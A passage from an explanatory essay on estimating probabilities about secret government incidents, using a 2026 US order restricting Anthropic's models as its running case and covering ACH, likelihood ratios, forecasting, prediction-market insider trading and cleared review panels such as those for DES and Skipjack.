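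The possibility of deception can greatly weaken evidence without making it worthless. Suppose a report like Semafor's would appear 50% of the time if the group had used the jailbreak and 5% of the time, through honest error, if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio would be 10. If there were also a 20% chance that someone would plant the report whether or not the group had used the jailbreak, the report would appear 60% of the time if it had and 24% of the time if it hadn't, and the ratio would fall to 2.5.

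Analysts can also explain away contrary evidence as deception, as they did when satellite photographs contradicted the Iraqi informant Curveball. Anyone who suspects deception should therefore decide in advance what evidence would count against it.

### The same evidence with likelihood ratios

With the first row removed, four explanations have one contradiction each. These contradictions differ in strength, but ACH counts them equally unless the analyst weights them differently. Heuer allowed analysts to replace the pluses and minuses with probabilities by asking how likely they would be to see each item if a given explanation were true. The next table shows these probabilities for the three rows that produced the four remaining contradictions. The percentages are invented for illustration.

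| Chance of seeing the evidence | Classified test | Foreign access | Conflict | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report that the NSA wanted controls before Fable came out | 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Officials say they first asked for a fix | 80% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| The government lifts the order within 18 days | 30% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| All three | 12% | 8% | 7.2% | 9% |
| New probability, starting from 25% each | 33% | 22% | 20% | 25% |

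The fourth row multiplies the three above it, which is correct only if the items are independent once we know which explanation is true. The last row divides each product by the sum of all four. The likelihood ratio for the classified test over a misreading is

(50/20) × (80/90) × (30/50) = 2.5 × 0.89 × 0.6 ≈ 1.3

The evidence therefore favours the classified test only slightly. In the ACH table, the claim that officials first asked for a fix counted as fully contradicting the conflict explanation. Here it is only weak evidence against that explanation, because officials who wanted to punish Anthropic would probably also say they had been reasonable.

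The ranking also depends on a single newspaper report. Without the Washington Post's account of the NSA's lobbying, the misreading explanation rises from 25% to 41%, and the classified test explanation falls from 33% to 22%. Checking that account would be the best first step toward improving the estimate.

#### Priors and supporting evidence

Analysis of competing hypotheses does not account for priors. Suppose a forecaster thinks the earlier quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes conflict twice as likely as each of the other three explanations, and so starts with 40% for conflict and 20% for each of the others. The same evidence would then give conflict 33%, the classified test 28%, misreading 21% and foreign access 18%. Someone who started with equal priors would favour the classified test instead, even if the two agreed about every item of evidence.

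Counting only contradictions also leaves out evidence that favors one explanation without contradicting the others. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, so that officials could make sure national security systems were "hardened enough". This remark contradicts none of the four explanations, so it would not change the ACH count. But officials who had seen Mythos find flaws in classified networks would have had a particular reason to talk about hardening those systems. If the remark was twice as likely under the classified test as under a misreading, it would double the odds in favor of the classified test, from about 1.3 to about 2.7.

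Vague explanations have an unfair advantage in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), because little evidence contradicts them. "Conflict", for instance, could lead to almost any hostile act. An explanation that allows many actions should give each a smaller probability. Comparing likelihoods accounts for this, whereas an analyst using ACH would mark whichever action occurred as consistent with the explanation.

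The disadvantage of likelihood ratios is that someone has to supply the numbers. The 33% estimate comes from three guesses per explanation, so it is less exact than it looks next to a plus sign. It is useful mainly for finding out which guesses matter.

### When several explanations are true

Both tables list the explanations as rivals, but officials could have had several reasons at once. Perhaps they knew what Mythos had done in a test on classified networks and therefore misread a minor jailbreak of Fable as a serious one. This combined explanation fits every remaining row of the ACH table. The test would explain the NSA's earlier lobbying, and the misreading would explain the quick reversal.

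An analyst who added this combination as a sixth column would have to rank it first, because no evidence contradicts it. But combining explanations usually removes contradictions, since each part can account for what the other can't. ACH doesn't penalize this, even though a combination can't be more probable than either of its parts. If there is a 50% chance that the test influenced officials and a 40% chance that they misread the jailbreak, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 20%. It may well be higher here, because frightened officials are probably more likely to misread a report.

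Asking a separate question about each possible cause is often better, such as whether officials would have issued the order without it. The probabilities that each cause was necessary can add up to more than 100%, because an order can have more than one necessary cause. The June order may well have needed both the jailbreak and something officials already believed about Mythos. Officials did not act before the jailbreak, even though the NSA's test came first, and Amazon's report seems weak grounds for restricting both models.

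### Does ACH improve judgement?

In a January 2000 paper, Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) had a significant advantage over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). Later experiments have mostly been disappointing.

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested whether ACH reduces the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It reduced this bias only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. The experienced participants had shown less of it to begin with. The study had only 24 participants, and some in the comparison group may already have known the method.

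#### The experiment with four tribes

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a larger test with 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly chose half of them to take a half-day ACH course and use the method on a task. The other half did the task in their own way and took the course afterwards.

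Analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captive came from. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts knew 12 facts about the captive, such as which languages he spoke, and they knew how common each trait was in each tribe. They could assume that all the information was accurate. If the 12 facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 46% that the captive was a Conda, 31% that he was a Dengo, 15% that he was a Bango and 8% that he was an Acanda.

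Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose the right tribe, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer. The method therefore made almost no difference to how often they were right, though a sample this small could miss a moderate effect.

Only 3 of the analysts using ACH took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the others. This was a serious omission, since the Conda were a much better answer than the Acanda mainly because there were six times as many of them. The 12 facts fitted the two tribes about equally well, raising the probability of the Acanda from 5% to 8% and that of the Conda from 30% to 46%.

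ACH did encourage some good habits. Of the analysts using it, 23 identified all 12 relevant facts, compared with 17 of the others. Fifteen ACH users checked how their conclusion would change under different assumptions, compared with only one of the others. But 20 of the 25 ended up with ties between tribes, like the four-way tie in the June table. Nine of them reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table.

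Only 5 of the 25 analysts followed Heuer's rule of counting just the contradictions. Most added up the supporting evidence as well, so the experiment is a better test of what analysts do after a short course than of ACH as Heuer designed it. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with such a neat problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is reasonable, but the task gave analysts all four possible answers at the start, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would have missed. That may be its main value in a case like the June order.

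In a questionnaire after the task, the same analysts gave a probability for each of the four tribes. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% among analysts using ACH and 154% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Analysts using ACH were much better at rating how useful each fact was, but analysts who rated the facts better did not give more accurate probabilities.

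Adjusting each analyst's answers to add up to 100% helped both groups and reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and groups of three gained much of the benefit of averaging. These results come from the same 50 people, so they do not independently confirm the finding about accuracy. They do suggest that anyone studying a secret incident could easily improve their estimates by having three people fill in the table separately and averaging their probabilities.

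#### Other tests and the case for a written table

In *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), Whitesmith tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. She adapted her scenario from the real intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. The possibility that a source was lying most influenced how credible participants found the information.

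Research on other people's judgement is probably relevant to intelligence analysts too, although analysts may differ from the participants in other psychology experiments. *Predicting Serial Position Effects* combines earlier studies and finds no compelling evidence that these biases affect intelligence work differently.

The *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments from seven articles. It concludes that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgements and may harm it, although parts of the technique may be useful. It recommends that agencies stop requiring analysts to learn or use ACH.

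Defenders of ACH can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Heuer valued the table as an audit trail, because a critic can see which evidence an analyst used and point to the mark they disagree with. Someone who distrusts the Post's report about the NSA can cross out that row of the June table and see what changes. This would be much harder with an essay arguing that politics caused the order.

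Little direct evidence supports this benefit either. Dhami and colleagues describe a study in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. All the groups still showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members began with similar beliefs. But every group used ACH, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

A table comparing the evidence for rival explanations can help in public disputes about secret evidence, where people often don't know exactly what they disagree about. It can show them where they differ, even if the count at the bottom is a poor guide to which explanation is true. People who use one should write down their priors beside it and estimate how strong each piece of evidence is.

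### Separating probability from confidence

Once analysts have an estimate, they have to report it in words that readers will understand. Heuer noted that "probably" could mean anything from 55% to 85%. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for this in a directive known as ICD 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives analysts two sets of terms for seven ranges of probability:

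| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece published in The Cipher Brief while Tulsi Gabbard was director of national intelligence, called for a version of the scale that is more useful to readers and easier for analysts to apply.

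The directive treats confidence as separate from probability. Probability is how likely something is to be true or to happen, while confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is, including the quality and quantity of the sources. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in half of 10,000 tosses can say with high confidence that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. Someone who gives a rumour a 50% chance of being true because they know nothing about it should have low confidence, since one good document could change the estimate a lot.

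The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. Analysts must also explain why they are uncertain, state any assumption crucial to the argument, assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, say what evidence would change their minds. Source descriptions can mention possible deception.

Agencies have struggled with the distinction. The original 2007 directive never defined confidence levels, according to a 2019 National Intelligence University paper (released by ODNI, 2024). Agencies mostly based them on the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

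The same paper calls probability and confidence "separate but not separable". An analyst can judge with moderate confidence that one country will probably invade another, but can't sensibly call the invasion almost certain while reporting low confidence, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

For the June order, the illustrative figures give a combined 75% to the three explanations in which officials had some reason beyond the jailbreak: the classified test, foreign access and conflict. Without the Post's report, the figure is 59%. Reserving 5% for the possibility that officials had carefully judged the jailbreak dangerous in itself lowers these figures to 71% and 56%, which are both in the "likely" range. A conclusion in the form that the directive requires might read:

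Officials likely had a reason for the June order beyond Amazon's jailbreak, and it is unlikely that they simply misread a minor finding. Confidence in both judgements is low because they rely heavily on one newspaper's account of what unnamed people said about the NSA, and the government has not released its evidence. Both judgements also assume that the NSA's concerns reached the people who decided on the order. A simple misreading would be more likely if records showed that those people had seen only Amazon's report, and less likely if notes showed them discussing the Mythos test before 12 June.

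## Forecasting when the truth may stay secret

Forecasters normally learn how good they are by comparing their probabilities with what happened. Someone who gives a 71% chance that officials had a reason for the June order beyond Amazon's jailbreak can't be scored until the government opens its records, which may never happen. Until then, careful forecasters can't show that they are better than careless ones, and overconfident forecasters face no penalty.

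Scoring forecasts only when the truth comes out causes a different problem, which is that it can reward forecasters for giving the wrong probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an incident was serious, and that the government publishes the file within ten years in 10% of serious cases and 40% of trivial ones. Out of 100 such incidents, 2 serious ones and 32 trivial ones become public, so only 6% of the scored cases are serious. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore say 6%, even though the actual probability is 20%.

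### Questions that someone can settle

Forecasters can replace the secret question with one that will get an answer, but each way of doing this has a weakness.

| Approach | Example question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast a visible consequence | Will Anthropic restore Fable 5 to US customers by 1 July 2026? | Several explanations may predict the same outcome |
| Wait for declassification | If the NSA's report on the Mythos test is public by 2051, does it say that the model got into more than half of the systems? | The wait is long, and the file may stay closed |
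| Ask a panel | In December 2027, will most of five named security experts think that Mythos probably got into at least one system? | The panel may be wrong |

#### Visible consequences

Useful consequences to forecast include the end of an order, a published report, and a public test in which another model matches the secret result. The forecasting company FutureSearch applied this approach to the June order in *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026). By 23 June, while the models were still offline, it had assigned probabilities to four possible causes and predicted what would happen under each.

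| Cause | Probability | Median date for Fable's return to Americans | Chance that it returns weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | 10% | 3 July | 14% |
| Danger in the model itself | 8% | 18 September | 58% |
| Foreign access | 30% | 9 July | 21% |
| Political leverage | 52% | 9 July | 22% |

Fable returned on 1 July, and FutureSearch judged that three of its four main forecasts had done well. But three of the four possible causes implied a return in early July, so the date is only some evidence against the fourth, a danger in the model itself, and barely helps distinguish the other three. The one clear miss may be more informative. FutureSearch had thought foreign users would probably not regain access in 2026, but they regained it on the same day as Americans, which is harder to explain if officials were mainly worried about foreign access, unless a new safeguard had addressed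 that worry.

Anthropic did add a new filter, which FutureSearch says blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Commerce Department's own AI lab tested it. The filter's effect on the forecast depends heavily on how the question is worded. FutureSearch describes the last column of its forecast in one place as the chance of reduced abilities, and in another as also covering stronger guardrails. If the filter counts as a "weakened" return, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a danger in the model itself from 8% to 20%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 4%.

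FutureSearch also forecast whether the government would let Americans use Fable again without tying access to its demands about jailbreaks. A "no" covered both a negotiated deal and a stalemate lasting past December, which are nearly opposite outcomes.

#### Waiting for the file

A forecasting question can be about the secret fact itself if it resolves when the files are declassified. But files from 2026 would normally open between 2036 and 2051, and few people will work hard for a score that arrives so late. Paying them doesn't solve this, because if a trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay $1 in 25 years is worth about 30 cents today. Its price would look like a 30% probability even if everyone was sure the answer was yes.

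The question also needs a rule for files that stay closed. Cancelling the question in that case brings back the selection problem, because forecasters would then be predicting only the cases that the government chooses to release. Asking them separately how likely release is under each answer helps readers correct for this selection.

#### Asking other people

A panel can answer within months, though it may add little if its members have read only the newspapers. Forecasters would also be predicting the panel's opinion, not what happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that Mythos got into the systems, and expects the panel to be right 80% of the time whatever the truth is. The chance that the panel says yes is then 32%, made up of a 16% chance that Mythos got in and the panel is right, and a 16% chance that it didn't and the panel is wrong. The forecaster should therefore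 answer 32% to the question about the panel while still believing 20%.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that needs no outcome at all. Forecasters report in turn, and after each report there is some chance that the market closes. The last forecaster's probability, r, then stands in for the truth. For most participants, the payment for having reported a probability p depends on

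r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)

This is highest when p equals r, so people do best by predicting what a better-informed person will conclude. The last forecaster is better informed because they have seen every earlier forecast. But on a classified question, all of those forecasts may rest on the same few press reports, so the last forecaster could be as wrong as the first.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that honesty is approximately the best strategy in this design if everyone else is honest too. It expresses more doubt about an ordinary market that settles on its own final price, which it calls a bubble without a fundamental value. One such market correctly predicted 75% of the results when researchers repeated earlier studies. But its traders had expected the real results to settle their bets, so its success doesn't show that settling a market on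 its own final price works.

### How far one incident should move a wider belief

Many people care about a secret incident mainly because of what it implies about AI in general. Suppose the alarming account is that Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems, and the wider claim is that hackers using AI will shut down an essential service in a large country for a week before 2030. A forecaster gives the wider claim a 50% probability if the account is true and 30% if it is false. Overall,

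P(wider claim) = P(account) × 50% + P(not account) × 30%

If the forecaster thinks the account is 20% likely, the wider claim has a probability of 34%. A convincing leak that raises the account to 50% raises the wider claim to only 40%. The general rule is

change in wider claim = change in account × (50% − 30%)

so a rise of 30 percentage points in the account becomes a rise of 6 points in the wider claim. Even proof of the account would take the wider claim no higher than 50%, and proof that it was false would bring it down to 30%.

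People who disagree about an incident's importance should therefore compare the two conditional probabilities, 50% and 30% here. If the probabilities are close, it hardly matters who is right about the incident.

Public tests of the same capability can bring the two probabilities closer together. Suppose researchers publish a test in which a similar model breaks into realistic copies of well-defended networks. The forecaster now knows that models can do this, whatever happened at the NSA, and might give the wider claim a 48% chance if the account is true and 45% if it is false. The same leak would then change the probability of the wider claim by about one percentage point. Similarly, people who already knew what Mythos could do with public code had less to learn from Warner's claim than people who didn't.

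The secret result would still matter for questions that public tests can't answer, such as whether the government's own networks are unusually weak. If an incident involved a behaviour that nobody had shown in public, one confirmed case could justify a large change in wider beliefs.

### Prediction markets when insiders may trade

Someone who knows a secret can profit by trading on it in a prediction market, where a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Their trades move the price towards the truth, so outsiders might learn from the price what officials won't tell them.

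The clearest alleged example involves the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, Army master sergeant Gannon Van Dyke helped plan the raid. Prosecutors allege that he opened an account on the Polymarket exchange on 26 December, bet about $33,000 on contracts about Venezuela and profited by about $410,000. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that the federal derivatives regulator had never before brought insider trading charges over such contracts. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection took place on 7 December, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

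#### How common informed bets are

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined every market that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defined longshots as bets of at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Only 14% of longshots won overall, but 52% won in markets on the military and defence. Winning longshots outnumbered losing ones during most of the last 12 hours before these markets closed.

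Longshots should win no more than 35% of the time if prices are accurate, so 52% is suspicious. But the collective acknowledges that chance or mispricing could explain some of the excess. The bets are also far from independent. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, 19 longshots from eight accounts won at once.

The records of individual accounts help a little in detecting inside knowledge. Among accounts that bet on longshots in markets on decisions by small official groups, 18% won at least 90% of those bets, compared with 11% in markets on elections and approval ratings, where inside knowledge is rarer. The 11% is a useful baseline because one lucky bet can give an account a perfect record.

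In a follow-up, Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identified 152 suspicious accounts in military markets. Other suspicions in 2026 included:

- more than 150 accounts that bet on an imminent US strike on Iran just before one began, as The Debrief relates from a New York Times report
- well-timed bets by new anonymous accounts on a ceasefire with Iran, described in Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026)
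- small bets that correctly named the next White House press secretary, which the exchange Kalshi was examining, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026)

Some of these people may just have guessed well. In *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, Abrams (2026) looked at a trader whose winning bets on Senate races had seemed suspicious to the New York Times. Abrams found that the trader had a much broader trading history, which suggested other explanations.

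A suspicious bet is also weak evidence that a secret operation is coming, because such operations are rare. Suppose 2% of weeks come right before an operation, and suspicious bets appear in 30% of those weeks and 5% of other weeks. A suspicious bet then raises the probability of an operation from 2% to about 11%.

#### What insiders distort

Insiders' profits come from other traders, who may respond by leaving the market or demanding better prices. An official who has bet on an order may also be able to influence its timing. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective warns that foreign intelligence agencies can watch public trades as easily as speculators can, so an accurate price might put soldiers in danger. Anyone who knows that others are watching for insiders can also place a misleading bet, which costs little in a small market.

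AI companies also have secrets that traders want. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes four accounts that together made over $13,000 when OpenAI released a model on 11 December 2025, two days before their bets' deadline. An employee who bets on a safety incident might be fired, but would not necessarily be breaking secrecy law.

#### Markets on the June order

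Traders were betting on the June order within days. Briefs' *Traders Bet Anthropic Gets Its AI Model Back By July* (2026), CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) and the exchange Kalshi published early prices. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026) lists later prices.

| Date | Exchange | Event | Price | What happened |
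|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Polymarket | Fable returns to US customers by 1 July | 67% | It returned on 1 July |
| 16 June | Kalshi | Fable returns before 1 July | 58% | It returned a day too late |
| 17 June | Polymarket | Government rescinds its ban on foreign use by 30 June | 29.5% | It lifted the order on 30 June |
| About 17 June | Kalshi | Fable returns before 17 July | 75% | It returned on 1 July |
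| 24 June | Polymarket | Fable returns to US customers by 1 July | 65% | It returned on 1 July |

Some of these markets were tiny. The one on the foreign ban had 190 traders and less than $2,000 available to trade against. On 24 June, Polymarket's contract for a return by 30 June cost 41 cents, while the one for a return by 1 July cost 65 cents. Taken literally, those prices implied a 24% chance that Fable would come back on exactly 1 July. Fable did come back that day, but people had traded only about $40 on the 30 June contract, so its price was close to meaningless.

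Prices showed little sign that officials were trading on the decision to lift the order. According to Orrery (2026), a contract on Fable's return stood at 99 cents on 1 July, up about 75 cents in a day, so it had cost about 24 cents on the day the government acted.

These contracts also reveal little about why the government imposed the order. The rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) would have counted a return that excluded foreigners, so traders did not even have to predict whether the restriction would end. The exchange relied mainly on Anthropic's statements to settle the contract, but could also use a consensus of credible reporting. Press reports can be wrong about even a simple event. For example, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) had to correct its report that Fable returned on 18 June.

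A contract on the government's later behaviour could be more revealing. In early July, traders gave a 31% chance that the government would remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. If it did so without restricting similar models from other companies, the political explanation for the June order would become more likely.

### When forecasters copy each other

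The Anti-Corruption Data Collective points out that fast traders can spot and copy bets that look like an insider's. A sharp rise in price may therefore come from one person's knowledge or mistake.

A community of forecasters can make the same error without betting. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each start at 20% and read the same report, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. Ana correctly moves to 43%. Ben reads the report, sees Ana's estimate and treats it as separate evidence. He multiplies by 3 twice and reaches 69%. Chloe counts the report, Ana's threefold increase and Ben's ninefold increase:

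1/4 × 3 × 3 × 9 = 20.25, or 95%

The community now seems nearly certain because of one report that justified a probability of only 43%. Averaging the three estimates gives 69%, which is still much too high.

Members can avoid this by writing down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's. They should also publish their starting points, their likelihood ratios and the evidence behind them, so that others can see what is new. A forecaster who knows only that Ana's estimate is 43% may reasonably move towards it, but shouldn't move again after reading her source. Market prices need the same care, since an article quoting them adds nothing for someone who has already used them.

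### Acting before the truth is known

Some decisions can't wait for the records. Suppose a hospital hears Warner's claim and considers spending $20,000 on urgent checks of its network. If the claim is true, the checks would avoid an expected loss of $500,000 from attacks. If it is false, they would achieve nothing. The hospital should pay for them if

P(claim) > $20,000 / $500,000 = 4%

Someone who gives the claim a 10% chance of being true and someone who gives it 60% should both agree to the checks, so they don't have to settle their disagreement first. If the hospital were instead considering a month without remote access, at a cost of $200,000, the threshold would be 40%, and only the second person should agree to it.

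The $500,000 needs as much scrutiny as the probability. If someone raises it to $500 million, the threshold falls to 0.004%, and almost any rumour would justify the checks. False alarms can also do harm beyond the money spent on them. Staff may ignore the next warning, and a restriction can take a useful tool away from defenders. FutureSearch reports that the security experts who protested against the June order thought it helped attackers more than it stopped them.

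Finding a step that makes sense under several explanations is often easier than deciding between them. A company that relied on Fable in June had good reason to arrange a second supplier whether officials were worried about hacking, foreigners or politics, because any of these could lead to another shutdown. Fixing known software flaws makes sense whether Mythos broke into classified systems or only found weaknesses in them, although the November outages are a reason to test patches before installing them. Checking every user's nationality would have helped only if foreign access was the problem, so the company could reasonably have put that off until it knew more, unless the law required it.

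People who act on an uncertain account should write down in advance what would change their minds, because later they will be tempted to read any news as support for what they did. FutureSearch kept its original forecast online and dated its revisions, so readers can see that its median date for Fable's return moved from 12 July to 7 July and then to 9 July. They can also see what it got wrong about foreign access. Someone who gives Warner's claim 20% might write:

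- Go above 60% if a named official who has read the test logs says that Mythos got into most of the systems.
- Go below 10% if such an official says that the testers stopped once the model had found flaws.
- Stay at 20% if another newspaper repeats Warner's words.
- Review the urgent spending on 1 March 2027 if nothing new has come out.

The forecaster can also use the list to check the estimate. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If nearly everything on the list would raise the estimate, it is probably already too low.

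## Outsiders cleared to see the evidence and report on it

The government could let an outsider read the logs of the Mythos test and tell the public what they contain, so forecasters wouldn't necessarily have to wait for the NSA to describe them. This outsider would be a cleared intermediary, which is a person or panel from outside the responsible agency who may see classified evidence and report a conclusion to people who aren't allowed to see it. The public would still have to take the conclusion on trust, but it could trust someone with less reason to mislead it.

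### What makes the report informative

A panel's approval is evidence only if the panel might have withheld it. Suppose a government wants people to use a secret cipher, and an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that the cipher is sound. The table shows how much three imaginary panels should change that estimate.

| Panel | Approves a sound cipher | Approves a flawed cipher | Likelihood ratio of approval | Chance it is sound after approval | Chance it is sound after an objection |
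|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 96% | 11% |
| Deferential | 98% | 90% | 1.1 | 72% | 32% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% | It never objects |

The last panel adds nothing, however distinguished its members are. The deferential panel's approval is nearly worthless too, although people should take notice if it ever objects.

For the public to hear about a flaw from a panel, five conditions have to hold:

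- Competence: the members can recognise the flaw.
- Independence: they are willing to report it.
- Access: the agency shows them the evidence that reveals it.
- Remit: the flaw falls within the question they have to answer.
- Dissent: a member who finds the flaw can publish it even if the others disagree.

If the panel approves every sound cipher and the conditions are independent of each other, the likelihood ratio of an approval is

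1 / (1 − c × i × a × r × d)

where the letters stand for the chances that the five conditions hold. If each is 90%, the panel reports only 59% of flaws and its approval has a ratio of 2.4. If half of the possible flaws lie outside the remit, the ratio falls to 1.5, even though the members are as able and honest as before.

A panel's remit is easy to overlook because the panel can correctly answer the wrong question. A panel asked whether Mythos found flaws in classified systems would say yes, which nobody disputes. To test Senator Warner's claim, the panel would have to report how many systems the model got into, out of how many, and what access the testers had given it.

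### The Senate committee and the Data Encryption Standard

In 1977 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began investigating claims that the NSA had sabotaged the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The committee oversees the NSA, so it could ask for secret papers and did not answer to the agency. According to its *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the staff interviewed scientists and engineers from government, IBM and the engineering profession, and analysed more than 200 pages of documents. The full study stayed classified.

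The committee admitted that it lacked technical competence and said it could not settle the argument about how long a machine would need to try every key. It reported that an "overwhelming majority" of the scientists it consulted thought DES would protect unclassified data for at least five to ten years. It did not say how many scientists it had asked, who they were or why the minority disagreed.

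The majority seems to have been right about those five to ten years, since nobody publicly built a key-searching machine until 1998, though a foreign intelligence service could have built one earlier and kept it secret. The minority also had a point. At a 1976 workshop, one scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key within a day. The 1998 machine needed about nine days but cost less than $250,000. A reader in 1978 who wanted to protect data for 20 years would have learned more from the minority's reasons than from the majority's conclusion.

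The committee also found that the NSA had not tampered with the design, and outside cryptographers later confirmed that the disputed tables were strong. But the committee's summary did not explain why they were strong, so readers at the time had to trust the committee. The summary disclosed that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", but not that the agency had wanted a key of only 48 bits.

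As further reassurance, the committee noted that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. This is good evidence that the agency knew of no weakness criminals could use, but much weaker evidence against a trap door that only the NSA could open, because such a trap door would not have endangered the banks.

The committee also found that the government had not harassed scientists working on computer security. It published this finding in April 1978, the same month George Davida received the order to keep his cipher device secret.

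### The Skipjack panel

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government listen in when it had legal authority. Two agencies would each hold part of every chip's key. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified it, so outsiders couldn't test it as they had tested DES. The president promised to let respected experts examine the cipher and publish their findings.

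NIST, the government's standards agency, invited 11 experts to review the cipher. They would need security clearances and would have to keep its workings secret. Six declined. If the most suspicious experts were the least willing to accept those terms, the five who agreed were probably friendlier to the project than cryptographers in general.

*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes what the five reviewers did. One worked at AT&T on a telephone device that used the chip, and another already knew the ciphers that the NSA used for classified data. Such ties made those two better qualified but less independent. Skipjack's designer explained every feature to the reviewers, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how his staff had tried to break it.

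The panel also ran its own tests on a supercomputer at the NSA, with help from the agency's staff. It asked Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer and leading critic of the DES key, to suggest tests. But the panel had only about five weeks between its first meeting and its report, and a full evaluation would have taken years of work. The members therefore mainly reviewed the NSA's evaluation, so their approval partly repeated the agency's own opinion.

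They concluded that there was no significant risk of anyone finding a shortcut through Skipjack, and that the cipher would be just as strong if its design became public. They also thought that nobody would break it by trying every key for 30 to 40 years. Its key was 24 bits longer than the DES key, and they assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months:

24 × 1.5 years = 36 years

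By this calculation, breaking Skipjack in 2029 would cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993. The panel was reassured that nobody had yet demonstrated an ability to break DES. Five years later, the key-searching machine broke it. If costs fell as the panel assumed, a government willing to spend about 1,000 times what that machine cost could have had a machine by about 2019, 26 years after the report, that broke Skipjack just as quickly.

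#### Blaze's finding

The panel put off judging the rest of the system, including the part that gave the government access, until a later report. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that users could defeat the government's access and still use the strong encryption. He had no classified information about the design. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), he recalls that the NSA had given him a sample device and agreed to let him publish his results.

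Blaze's finding damaged the case for the project, which depended on the government being able to listen, though it did not contradict the panel's verdict on the cipher. The panel had said that the cipher had to stay secret partly because publishing it would help people build devices without government access, but Blaze got around the access feature while the cipher was still secret.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied that government researchers already knew determined users could do this and had accepted it. It added that Blaze's techniques were too slow for ordinary phone calls and did not weaken anyone's privacy. If those researchers did know, the public still learned of the weakness from an outsider with a sample device, and the official review had not yet mentioned it.

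#### After declassification

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, and cryptographers began attacking it immediately. The cipher scrambles each message in 32 rounds. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, show how to break a 31-round version slightly faster than trying every key. They could also break a 32-round version in seconds on a personal computer after removing three of its 320 XOR operations, each of which combines two strings of bits.

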